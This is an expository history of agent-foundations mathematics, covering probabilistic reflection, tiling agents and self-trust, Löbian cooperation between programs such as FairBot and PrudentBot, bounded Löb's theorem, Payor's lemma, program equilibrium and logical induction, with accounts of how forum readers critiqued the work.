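Under the schema, if the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, the reasoner is certain that it does. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, tested this on the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Believing the sentence makes it false, and disbelieving it makes it true. The reasoner assigns it a probability of exactly 0.3. It is certain that this probability lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but gives only 30 percent probability to its being below 0.3. The reasoner can know its own probabilities to any desired precision but never exactly, and this inexactness prevents the contradiction.

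The proof that such a P exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which economists use to show that games have equilibria. It starts with the coherent assignments, which obey the laws of probability and give the axioms probability 1. For any assignment P, one lists every true statement of the form "the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b", then collects all the coherent assignments that give every statement on the list probability 1. An assignment satisfies the schema if it belongs to its own collection.

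Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some assignment does, provided that the collections are never empty, contain all mixtures of their members and do not change too abruptly as P varies. The strict inequalities ensure the last condition, because if P gives φ a probability strictly inside an interval, so does every assignment close enough to P. With exact statements such as "the probability of φ is 0.3", the slightest change in P would change the list.

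Christiano brought the idea to a week-long workshop with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász. They spent the week proving that one version after another could not work, and found a promising one the day after the workshop was due to end.

### What outside readers did with the reflection paper

MIRI announced the draft on 22 March 2013 and directed feedback to LessWrong. A reader there objected that the main theorem was trivial as stated, because an assignment using only the values 0 and 1 would satisfy it. The authors agreed that a missing prime mark had limited the theorem to sentences of the original language, when it should have covered the larger language that can mention P. The proof already established the stronger claim. An assignment using only 0 and 1 fails in the larger language because that language contains a sentence G that states "the probability of G is less than 0.5". If P(G)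 is 0, the schema makes the reasoner certain that P(G) is less than 0.5, which is what G states, so P(G) must be 1. If P(G) is 1, the same reasoning requires it to be 0.

The mistake was typographical, but it made the central theorem almost vacuous, and one author thought that everyone else had missed it. A commenter suspected that the schema had no force because it runs in only one direction, but learned that a partial converse follows from it: if the reasoner assigns positive probability to P('φ') lying in [a, b], then P(φ) lies in [a, b]. Another pointed out that the theorem did not allow the starting axioms to mention P, which could leave gaps in applying it to set theory. Christiano agreed that a more general version would be useful but did not see how to get one. By 26 March the authors had posted a revision.

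The mathematician John Baez discussed the draft in a Google+ post, which was reshared 26 times, and then in a longer blog article. Yudkowsky updated his own post with a link to the Google+ discussion. The clearest effect was on MIRI's reputation. One LessWrong reader reported being considerably more confident that MIRI could produce original mathematics and attract people to do more of it, because Baez and another prominent mathematician, Timothy Gowers, had taken an interest. A philosopher working on probabilities that refer to themselves consulted the draft in June and later cited it in a journal article. In October Christiano presented the result at Harvard's logic seminar, according to MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013).

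### The limits of probabilistic reflection

Kakutani's theorem shows that a suitable P exists, but not how to compute it. Yudkowsky said so in his announcement and added that the obstacle would remain until someone had both a computable version and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it.

The reasoner also cannot be certain of the reflection schema itself. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than 1". If P(G) were less than 1, the schema would make the reasoner certain of this, and therefore certain of G, so P(G) must be 1. The reasoner is then certain of G, and so certain that P(G) is less than 1. If it were also certain that it obeyed the schema and that its probabilities were coherent, it could repeat the argument above and conclude that P(G) is 1, contradicting what it already believes. The reasoner therefore obeys the schema but cannot be certain that it does,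 so it still cannot fully endorse its own reasoning.

A reader on the LessWrong thread found a different problem when trying to combine the schema with updateless decision theory. An agent may choose B, which pays 5, or A, which pays 10 if a sentence G is false and nothing if G is true. G is the sentence "the probability of G is less than 0.1", so its probability is exactly 0.1 and A is worth 9. However, the schema permits an assignment in which the agent is certain to choose B and G would be more likely than not if the agent chose A. The agent then values A at less than 5, so it chooses B and never tests the mistaken belief. Someone else replied that they had run into similar trouble. The schema does not constrain the agent's beliefs about the consequences of actions that it is certain not to take, and a decision theory depends on those beliefs.

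The schema does avoid one consequence of Löb's theorem. In ordinary arithmetic, a sentence asserting its own provability must be provable. The corresponding sentence here, "the probability of this sentence is above one half", can consistently have probability 1 or 0. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, a 2014 follow-up, examined such sentences after a discussion at a MIRIx workshop in Seattle, one of the locally organised events that MIRI supported.

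### Sawin and Demski's impossibility result

Ideally, the probabilities a reasoner relies on would settle on the truth. At a MIRI workshop in July 2013, Will Sawin, of Princeton, and Abram Demski, then at the University of Southern California, found a limit on how far this is possible. Their result concerns Π₁ and Π₂ statements. A Π₁ statement says that every number passes some test that a computer can carry out, for example that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A Π₂ statement says that every number has some relation, which a computer can check, to at least one other number, for example that beyond any number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2.

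A reasoner should apparently grow more confident in a true Π₁ statement as it checks more cases and finds no exception. Sawin and Demski showed that if a computable process becomes certain of all true Π₁ statements in the limit, and its probabilities converge to a coherent assignment, then it also becomes certain that some true Π₂ statement is false.

A short argument shows why. Let Pₘ(S) be the probability that the process gives to S at stage m, and let S be the statement "for every k there is a stage m later than k at which Pₘ(S) is below 1/k". Suppose that S is false. Then for some k the probability of S never falls below 1/k after stage k. That is a true Π₁ statement, so the process gives it a probability that rises towards 1. This statement implies that S is false, so the probability of S must fall towards 0, which contradicts the supposition. S is therefore true, so its probability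 keeps dropping below every positive threshold. If the probability converges, it converges to 0.

The result ruled out a natural standard for handling logical uncertainty, namely that a computable process should both learn every true universal generalisation and avoid being certain of falsehoods. The logical inductors of 2016 do not meet the first requirement, since they never become certain of a statement that their axioms do not prove.

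According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), the technical report dated from July 2013, but MIRI released it only in December 2014. The theorem was not secret in the sense of MIRI's later policy, and workshop participants described it in forum comments. One commenter asked whether it was a special case of a theorem that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir had published in 1982. Another answered that it probably was not, because the earlier theorem covered probability assignments that the language could not define, whereas Sawin and Demski's were computable. Readers needed a precise statement of the theorem to make this comparison, and passing mentions in comments seldom include one.

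### Reflective oracles

After the exchange about choosing between A and B, a LessWrong commenter suggested applying the reflection schema to ordinary game theory. Each player would use P to calculate the expected payoff of each move and choose the best one. Since P also describes the other players, who reason in the same way, their choices would form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

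Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano later developed reflective oracles, which serve the same purpose with computer programs in place of logical sentences. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult. It answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may toss coins and may itself consult the oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less, but may answer at random if the two are equal.

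Allowing the oracle to answer at random resolves the obvious paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than one half, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. An oracle that always gave the same answer, yes or no, would be wrong. If it says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and the rules allow the oracle to answer at random in that case. Kakutani's theorem again shows that a consistent set of answers exists for all programs at once.

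Reflective oracles let an agent reason about agents exactly as powerful as itself, which standard models of ideal reasoners do not allow. They do not show how a real system could do this, because no program can compute such an oracle. They also do not address the original problem, because an agent that can ask an oracle what its successor will do does not need to decide whether everything its successor proves is true.

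### Weaver's systems that verify their own soundness

In late 2013 the mathematician Nik Weaver took up the problem in a paper on formal systems that verify their own soundness. He added a predicate to Peano Arithmetic for sentences that are "assertible". The extended system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, and Weaver used this to resolve several paradoxes about agents that may act only under precisely stated conditions. An agent can accept a successor's proof as grounds for acting if it needs to know only that the success of its plan is assertible.

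The system cannot in general infer φ from "φ is assertible", because the old contradiction would then return. Weaver's proposal therefore lowers the standard for acting to one that a system can apply to itself, and its value depends on whether assertibility is a good enough reason to trust a machine. The proposal may also permit procrastination, because agents that can always accept one another's assurances have no evident reason to stop putting off action.

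A LessWrong reader tested the logic on the sentence "this sentence is not assertible". The system proves the sentence false, but it cannot prove that the sentence is not assertible, only that if it were, a contradiction would be assertible too. The reader urged "someone who's actually working on the real math" to take a look. Weaver, a professional logician outside MIRI, applied the tools of his field in his paper, and one commentator later counted his interest among the benefits of publishing the problem.

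### Whether the obstacle matters

Much of the thread on the tiling draft was about whether anyone should work on the problem. One commenter wrote that a self-improving AI might as well be modelled on the Chinese economy, or on a chess program that adjusts its own settings. They asked for a reason to think the draft's model was more than one of, say, ten billion equally plausible ones. They also suspected that improving people's reasoning and concern for global welfare would reduce the risk with fewer resources.

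Yudkowsky replied with a different chess example. Knowing how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is not nearly enough to build a strong chess computer, he argued, but someone who could not describe even that method would be confused about the game. He also said that a list of five important properties the tiling design lacked would by itself make the draft worth writing. His reply is a fair defence of studying a simplified model, but it does not show that the model keeps the part of the problem that will matter in practice.

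The draft has 259 comments on LessWrong. Nate Soares, one of its most useful readers, wrote a public walkthrough for less technical readers, with a list of typos and suggestions, and later joined MIRI. Scepticism persisted outside the forum. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* records a discussion between the grantmaker and MIRI in which a participant named Jacob denied that AI researchers generally regarded reflection as an important problem.

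Christiano, who had helped refine the tiling work, made the most detailed objection in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. He considered an AI that shares its designers' values and estimates things as well as they do. He argued that such an AI could estimate how much good a proposed successor would do, as it would estimate anything else. If its estimates were good, it would judge the successor correctly without any special theory of self-trust. Christiano concluded that people would probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, or could safely leave it to such an AI.

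He also doubted that small risks would pile up over a huge number of changes. Ten improvements of 30 percent each multiply efficiency by more than 13, and by then the system would be so much better at designing AI that the earlier work would be obsolete. Older versions could also watch newer ones at work. He did not think that self-trust should be an axiom. People trust their own judgement because it has served them well, and they set it aside when they learn something new. A reasoner that discovers it gives 49 percent to the sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability" can change its mind and believe the sentence.

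Fallenstein replied on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum in *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, after discussing the matter with Yudkowsky and Soares, and conceded a good deal. If people could build a first system that had the right goals, reasoned as well as they did and had a design clean enough to monitor, then ten or twenty supervised improvements might well produce a system that could work out the rest. Fallenstein had not considered this argument and expected to change research topics somewhat as a result.

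The remaining disagreement was about the first system. Fallenstein doubted that anyone could justifiably trust it in time to reason well about problems unlike those in its tests. A machine might prove fifty impressive theorems and still fail when it had to revise its basic picture of the world, or recognise that it was part of that world. For many tasks, formal proof offers confidence that testing cannot, so Fallenstein planned to keep studying systems that use something like proof for their critical decisions. Christiano replied that he saw no special role for proofs, and that ordinary methods could probably handle a system that predicted well in some situations and badly in others. He agreed that giving the first system the right goals was the harder problem, but was less convinced that research on self-modification would help with it.

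Others replied to Christiano that an AI specialising in mathematics and programming might start designing its successors before it could judge the risks as well as a person could. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had called this a "competence gap" in private correspondence, and a commenter brought the term into the public discussion. Christiano thought a gap was plausible, but he would be surprised if an AI understood why its successors would be capable without understanding why they would want the right things.

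Fallenstein also described a way to avoid the obstacle by leaving one part of a system fixed. Milawa, a proof-checking program, starts with a small verifier. A user can replace it with a more powerful one after proving that the new verifier accepts only theorems that the old one could also accept. The part of the program that makes the replacement never changes, so the proof need not cover it, and the obstacle does not arise. Fallenstein thought this might suffice for an AI that helps its programmers with low-level tasks. It is less suitable for an AI that acts in the world, because the AI or something else could alter the supposedly fixed part.

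### Later attempts

In 2021, a LessWrong contributor argued that the obstacle rests on a misreading of Löb's theorem. Any agent that acts on its proofs already assumes that its logic, L, describes the world correctly, even though it cannot prove this in L. It could rely in the same way on proofs in L from any other source, including a successor.

A critic replied that this amounts to a stronger system, L′, which trusts L but not itself. The author answered that the agent's reasoning would not change and that the belief in L's correctness would stay outside the logic. The critic then asked how such an agent would behave differently from the one in the 2013 draft, which already used L and still could not approve its successor.

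After several rounds they agreed to distinguish what an agent can prove from what it assumes when it acts. The author accepted Löb's theorem and the proofs in the draft, and disputed only the definition of trust. On the author's definition, A trusts B if the assumptions A acts on cover everything B can prove in L. That is enough for a single handover to an agent that only proves things. But if B then builds C, the difficulty returns at this second handover, because B also relies on the correctness of L, and A's trust in proofs made within L does not extend to that decision.

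Other researchers have moved away from proof. Logical inductors come to trust their own future judgements through market-like prices, and LessWrong's list of tiling posts includes attempts by the contributor Diffractor to build tiling agents from logical inductors. Soares also found a tiling result, which MIRI did not publish. In November 2024 Demski advertised for collaborators on tiling. A reader replied that a system with a "fixed meta level" might be easier to analyse and still powerful enough to be useful, which is close to the idea behind Milawa.

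Demski has since studied tiling in agents that maximise expected utility under versions of updateless decision theory. His reasons are that powerful systems may gain access to their own code or neural weights, and that it is prudent to prepare for this even if their developers think they have ruled it out.

An agent that relies on estimates needs some assurance about its own future choices. A 2025 tiling paper assumed, roughly, that the agent knows exactly which action its future self will judge best. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens this assumption by allowing the agent's expectation to be off by an amount ε. The tiling guarantee then weakens by no more than ε, so the agent never expects to gain more than ε by modifying itself. For the guarantee to become exact, ε has to shrink to zero as the agent learns, and it has to do so uniformly across every modification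 the agent might make, because each modification changes what the agent later observes.

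## Programs that cooperate by proof, from a forum post to a logic journal

Löb's theorem stops a proof-based agent from approving its successor, but it can lead two programs to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Vladimir Slepnev posted the idea on LessWrong in 2010, and a version for programs with limited resources appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019.

### Cooperation between identical programs

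In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other players' programs before it chooses a move. The programs are in program equilibrium if no player could do better by replacing only their own. The payoffs below are typical of a Prisoner's Dilemma, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
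|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Tennenholtz's program compares the two texts, cooperates if they are identical and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who switches to a different program gets at most 1, because the other player's program then defects. The same method works in other games, for any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as the others could hold them to. Each program plays its part in that outcome if the texts match, and punishes any player whose text differs.

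These equilibria are fragile. Critch (2016) pointed out in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that both programs defect if a comment is added to one of them, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python.

### Slepnev's proof search

Slepnev's *AI cooperation in practice* (2010) replaced the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. Program A searches every proof up to an enormous length for one showing that A and B return the same value. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. B does the same, perhaps with a different proof system and length limit. Slepnev thought he could prove that they would cooperate, but he had studied the relevant logic for only four days and warned that his proof was "probably wrong or incomplete".

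Several readers expected the search to fail. One argued that a program looking for a proof of its own output would first have to determine that output, and so on without end. Another asked whether every intermediate proof would fit under the length limit, which was the hardest question to settle. The votes did not reliably indicate who was right, and one participant complained that readers were rewarding mistaken criticisms over accurate replies. Some readers did work through the proofs, and Slepnev thanked them for checking.

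In 2012 Slepnev posted parts of a paper as *Loebian cooperation, version 2*. A reader found that he had been careless about proof lengths. For example, combining two proofs takes extra symbols, and proofs might be written very inefficiently in some formal systems. Slepnev accepted these points. His argument also relied on a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which he had stated in the draft but not yet proved.

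That year Slepnev also found Tennenholtz's paper by accident. He wrote in *AI cooperation is already studied in academia* (2012) that he had searched the literature with the wrong keywords. Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician who had searched at his request, had missed it too. As far as Slepnev knew, cooperation through Löb's theorem was still new, but the forum had reinvented the version that compares program texts. A commenter observed that academics avoid such duplication partly because colleagues can tell them what an idea is already called, which nobody had done for Slepnev in two years of open posting.

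### Why two FairBots cooperate

LaVictoire and five others developed the idea at a MIRI workshop in Berkeley in April 2013. The resulting paper, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, credits Slepnev with the central result. It cites his "unpublished draft", although his first version had been on a public forum for more than three years.

The paper's simplest agent, FairBot, cooperates if Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Suppose two people write FairBots separately. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second", let B be "the second cooperates with the first", and let □ stand for "Peano Arithmetic proves". Peano Arithmetic can then prove each of these lines:

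1. □B → A and □A → B, because each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other will.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), by combining the two parts of line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem applied to line 4.

Both programs therefore find the proofs they search for and cooperate. The argument depends only on what the programs do, so they can be written in different programming languages and even use different formal systems.

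No similar argument leads to mutual defection, though it might seem just as consistent. FairBot defects only when there is no proof that its opponent will cooperate, and Peano Arithmetic can never prove that a statement has no proof, since this would amount to proving its own consistency.

As long as Peano Arithmetic proves only truths, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It defects against DefectBot, which always defects. But it also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting.

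### What PrudentBot adds

PrudentBot cooperates only if the opponent passes two tests:

- Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- Peano Arithmetic, with an added axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the second test, and FairBot passes it only because of the added axiom. To show that FairBot defects against DefectBot, one must know that Peano Arithmetic does not prove the false statement that DefectBot cooperates.

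| Opponent | FairBot's payoff | PrudentBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third party. If an agent provably cooperates with FairBot, FairBot provably cooperates in return, just as CooperateBot does, so the agent can't tell the two apart using only proofs about how they treat it.

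Barasz and colleagues defend taking advantage of CooperateBot, which may seem unfair, by arguing that many things in the world behave like CooperateBots but are not owed fairness. Their example is a person with a cold who could go out and infect friends. The virus has not "defected" by mutating into something worse, but that is no reason to do it the favour of spreading it. In his LessWrong post announcing the preprint on 7 June 2013, LaVictoire added that if a person cares about what happens to the other party, the payoffs may no longer form a Prisoner's Dilemma.

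The workshop's main practical contribution was a program, written by Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff, that calculates the outcome between two modal agents without searching through proofs. Modal agents, which include FairBot and PrudentBot, choose by what is provable about the opponent's behaviour towards them and towards simpler agents. LaVictoire had earlier posted an agent called Masquerade on the forum, but it failed to cooperate with the original FairBot. He recalled that the group found no better agent until it had the program.

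PrudentBot is not the best agent in every contest, and perhaps no agent can be. TrollBot, for instance, cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so CooperateBot does better against it than PrudentBot does. The paper left open whether "best" could still be usefully defined despite such examples. It also asked about other games, and a forum follow-up, *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, showed that matching pennies has no Nash equilibrium when modal agents play it.

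LaVictoire et al. (2014) presented a version at a workshop of AAAI, a major AI conference, which gave academics a way to find the work. Both versions assumed agents that could find proofs of any length.

### Limiting the length of proofs

No computer can run an unlimited proof search. Barasz and colleagues set this problem aside, remarking that logicians already knew versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, so all their theorems would carry over with suitable limits. Andrew Critch, a MIRI researcher whom they had thanked for comments, was less sure. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, he recalled that several people expected the result to hold, but that he had never seen a satisfactory proof. He noted that results sometimes go unwritten because they are hard to write up, and that "sometimes, things are hard to write up because they're false." Earlier work by the logician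 Pavel Pudlák and some LessWrong posts came close but did not quite cover these agents, whose code often refers to the lengths of proofs about them.

Critch counted characters, since a single line of a proof can be too long for any computer. Write □ₙP for "P has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about a number k. His theorem concerns a proof system that can prove, for all k,

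□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)

If f grows fast enough, the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For efficient proof systems, f only needs to grow faster than the logarithm of k.

The proof follows the standard proof of Löb's theorem while keeping track of proof length. It constructs a sentence ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". The limit g(k) grows faster than log k but more slowly than f(k).

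1. Suppose that ψ(k) has a proof this short. The system can check it and extend it to a proof of p(k), which for large k takes fewer than f(k) characters.
2. By the assumption about the system, p(k) follows. A short proof of ψ(k) therefore implies p(k), which is exactly what ψ(k) means, so the system has now proved ψ(k) for all large k at once.
3. The general proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds only about log k characters. So ψ(k) does have a short proof when k is large, and p(k) is true.

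For FairBot, p(k) is "FairBot with limit k cooperates with a copy of itself", and f(k) is k. The limit grows much faster than the number of digits needed to write it. For example, a limit of 10¹⁰⁰ characters takes only 333 binary digits. Critch reported that he and the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had asked all at first either expected the two programs to defect or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

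He also proved a version for programs that differ from one another. Each program's proof limit is longer when its opponent's code is longer, and each must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Any two such programs cooperate once their basic limits are large enough. The theorem limits only the length of the proofs, and searching for them could still take impossibly long.

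### From preprint to journal

Critch posted the first version of the preprint on 12 February 2016 and the third on 31 March, the day MIRI (2016) announced it. He asked readers of his website to email him suggestions. In July, an outside reader, Stevens (2016), published an objection that two others had helped him formulate, titled *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*. He accepted that the theorem might be correct but doubted that it applied to real programs. Peano Arithmetic has "non-standard" interpretations, which contain extra numbers larger than every ordinary one. If the threshold were one of those, no program that anyone could run would reach it.

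The objection seems mistaken. Critch's theorem places the threshold outside the formal system, as an ordinary number. For any ordinary k above it, the system proves that FairBot cooperates, and whatever the system proves holds in every interpretation, including the standard one. Still, Stevens had checked the step from the theorem to its application, a step that a reader interested only in the logic might have skipped.

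A fifth version of the preprint appeared on 24 August 2016. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the paper online on 2 April 2019, more than three years after the first version, under the new title *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem* (Critch, 2019). The published version gives the logic more prominence. Its abstract presents two separate theorems and mentions formal verification software as an application. The references add an early paper by Pudlák and drop Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear strategy, which the preprint had offered as a model for studying simple games first. The referees' reports are not public, so it is unclear which changes the referees requested.

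Journal publication did little to speed up circulation, since anyone could already read the preprint. MIRI announced the article in a newsletter the following year and called the notice "belated." But the article gave other academics a refereed proof to cite for a claim that the 2014 paper had made without one.

### Payor's lemma

Four years later, the forum produced a simpler route to cooperation. On 5 February 2023, Critch, in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, published a lemma by James Payor: if a system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". The condition then means that the group will cooperate if it can verify that a proof of cooperation would be enough to make it cooperate. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* explains the proof, which has six lines:

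1. x → (□x → x), because a true statement follows from anything.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because the system can prove line 1 and apply it inside □.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because the system has proved line 4.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Critch estimated that starting from a proof of Löb's theorem would take about 18 lines. Payor's proof needs no specially constructed self-referential sentence like ψ, because the condition on x already has the necessary structure. In the comments, Payor said his original idea was to reason about the opponent while assuming that whenever the opponent checks whether one will cooperate, the answer is yes.

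Readers improved the post in the same thread. One supplied a second proof using possible worlds. Another noticed that Critch's way of combining the members' proof systems needed a further condition, and Critch agreed he should state it. A third asked whether there was a version academics could cite. Critch was still working out a version for limited proofs, and his 2016 theorem could not automatically replace it.

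Payor (2023) followed in March with five related methods in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*. LessWrong's page on *Payor's Lemma* suggests that the lemma might also extend to agents uncertain about each other, where Löb's theorem breaks down. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* was one attempt at this extension. Its author later added a note of caution but stood by some of its core intuitions.

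### Simulation and later academic work

Academic researchers had been seeking alternatives to matching texts since at least 2010. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, looked for combinations of moves that are consistent with every program's conditions. Barasz and colleagues objected that there may be several such combinations, or none, so the approach does not always determine what a program should do.

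A program could also run its opponent's code, but two programs that do this will simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a simple program that avoids the problem. It cooperates at once with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its move. If ε is 1 percent, two copies will go through an average of 100 levels of simulation before one cooperates, and then every level above it cooperates too. The program needs no theorem-proving, but a defector can exploit it 1 percent of the time. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also notes that it can take a long time to run.

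Much of the later academic work builds on simulation. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, presented at AAAI in 2023, extends Oesterheld's approach to players with private information and ensures that the programs halt even when there are more than two. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies which outcomes such programs can sustain. *Parametric Open Source Games*, a 2026 conference paper, replaces program texts with the adjustable parameters of learning systems. In one model, it derives the exact point at which selfish learning shifts from defection towards cooperation.

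Ideas have also moved from papers back to the forum. Critch and two co-authors set out ten open problems in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022). In *Open technical problem*, Critch asked LessWrong readers to help find a proof of Löb's theorem that refers to itself directly, a problem he had posed in a paper.

Practical contests remain much cruder than the theory. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, recalled a tournament in which many entrants cooperated with any program containing an agreed string that meant "I will cooperate with you". This rule is easy to compute and still works when other parts of the code change slightly, but a program can include the string and defect anyway.

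## Logical induction, from forum posts to the 2016 paper

FairBot defects unless it finds a proof within its limit. A reasoner that has to act before it finds a proof needs to assign probabilities to statements it has neither proved nor refuted. *Logical Induction* (2016), by five MIRI researchers, defined what it means to assign such probabilities well and gave an algorithm that does it. The work began in posts on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, but MIRI kept the final result private until the paper was ready.

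### Why theorems get probability 1

Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, arithmetic proves it, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. The rules of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. So if φ is true, a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated any digits. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues use this example in *Logical Induction* (2016) and trace the difficulty to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

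One traditional defence of these rules is that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Logical facts make this standard too demanding. Suppose a reasoner gives φ a probability of 10 percent and sells, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if φ is true. If the digit is a 7, a bookmaker who has calculated it can buy the ticket for a guaranteed profit of 90 cents. To be safe from every possible bookmaker, the reasoner would have to know every logical fact. The philosophers Ian Hacking, in 1967, and Ellery Eells, in 1990, had called for a weaker standard. The 2016 paper supplies one by considering only bookmakers with limited computing power.

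### Earlier probabilities on sentences

Haim Gaifman worked out in 1964 what it means for probabilities on sentences to respect logic. The mathematician Qiaochu Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, states the conditions as follows. An assignment P is coherent if:

- P gives probability 1 to a trivially true statement.
- P gives logically equivalent statements the same probability.
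- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), for all φ and ψ.

A coherent assignment that gives the axioms probability 1 is equivalent to picking a model at random, where a model is a complete mathematical world in which the axioms hold. Every theorem is true in every model, so it has probability 1. Coherence therefore allows uncertainty about statements the axioms do not settle, but not about a distant digit of π, which they do settle.

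Later researchers kept coherence as a goal for the long run. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues constructed probability assignments under which examples can confirm a universal generalisation, but Sawin and Demski showed that no computable process can approximate the proposal. Also in 2012, Demski suggested a prior (a starting distribution) that a program can approximate. It builds a theory by drawing sentences at random, favouring short ones, and keeping each one consistent with those already kept. A sentence's probability is its chance of ending up in the theory.

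Demski's prior has trouble with Peano Arithmetic because it treats the theory's infinitely many axioms of induction as independent. If each had a 99 percent chance of acceptance, the chance of accepting 1,000 of them would be about 1 in 23,000, and the chance of accepting all of them would be zero. Nate Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, described this as a weakness that the prior shares with Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every program that could have produced the data and favours the short ones.

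In 2014, Christiano instead relaxed coherence itself. He proposed that the rule that B must be at least as probable as A should apply only after the reasoner has proved that A implies B. This removes the demand for unlimited knowledge, but leaves open what to believe about an implication the reasoner suspects but has not proved.

### Two partial methods

Scott Garrabrant, of MIRI and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the next steps in a series of forum posts. Some of this work concerned statistical patterns. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) proposed a minimum standard based on a sequence of enormous powers of 3. Benford's law predicts that about 30.1 percent of such numbers begin with a 1. A reasoner that cannot calculate the numbers should therefore assign a probability close to 0.301 that any given one begins with a 1.

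The task is harder if answers arrive late and depend on one another. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a block are either all true or all false, depending on whether a distant digit of π is even or odd. A reasoner that cannot calculate the digit should assign each sentence a probability of 50 percent. But if the block of 1,000 is true, at least 90 percent of the sentences so far are true, and if the next block, of 10,000, is false, the proportion falls to 10 percent or less.

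A common way of combining forecasters gives more weight to those with good records. After a long block of true statements, this method would follow a forecaster who always answers "true", even though the next block might be entirely false. Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor avoided this problem in an April 2016 paper on learning with unbounded delays by scoring forecasters only on predictions spaced widely enough that the answer to one arrives before the next is due. Each block then counts about once, however long it is. An outside reviewer later found gaps in the proofs, and Taylor supplied clarifications.

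The other strand concerned logical relations. A reasoner can be coherent in the limit and still give 100 percent to both "this program prints an odd number" and "this program prints an even number" until it has run the program. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) ruled this out for patterns that a program can list. Suppose a program lists an endless series of triples of sentences, and exactly one sentence in each triple is provably true. The three probabilities must add up to nearly 1 for triples far enough along the list, even if nobody has yet proved which sentence is true.

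A modified version of Demski's prior meets this condition. It randomly draws whole programs that can each print an endless list of sentences. One program prints "exactly one of these three is true" for every triple in the series, so the prior can accept the entire pattern in a single draw. In the forum post *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Garrabrant credited the proof mainly to Fallenstein.

On 21 April 2016, in MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, Soares announced both results and asked whether one algorithm could solve both subproblems. Neither existing method helped with the other's subproblem. One built random theories and checked them for consistency, while the other ranked forecasters by their records and ignored logic. Soares thought neither paper was particularly compelling on its own, but he was interested that simple methods for two such modest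 aims conflicted.

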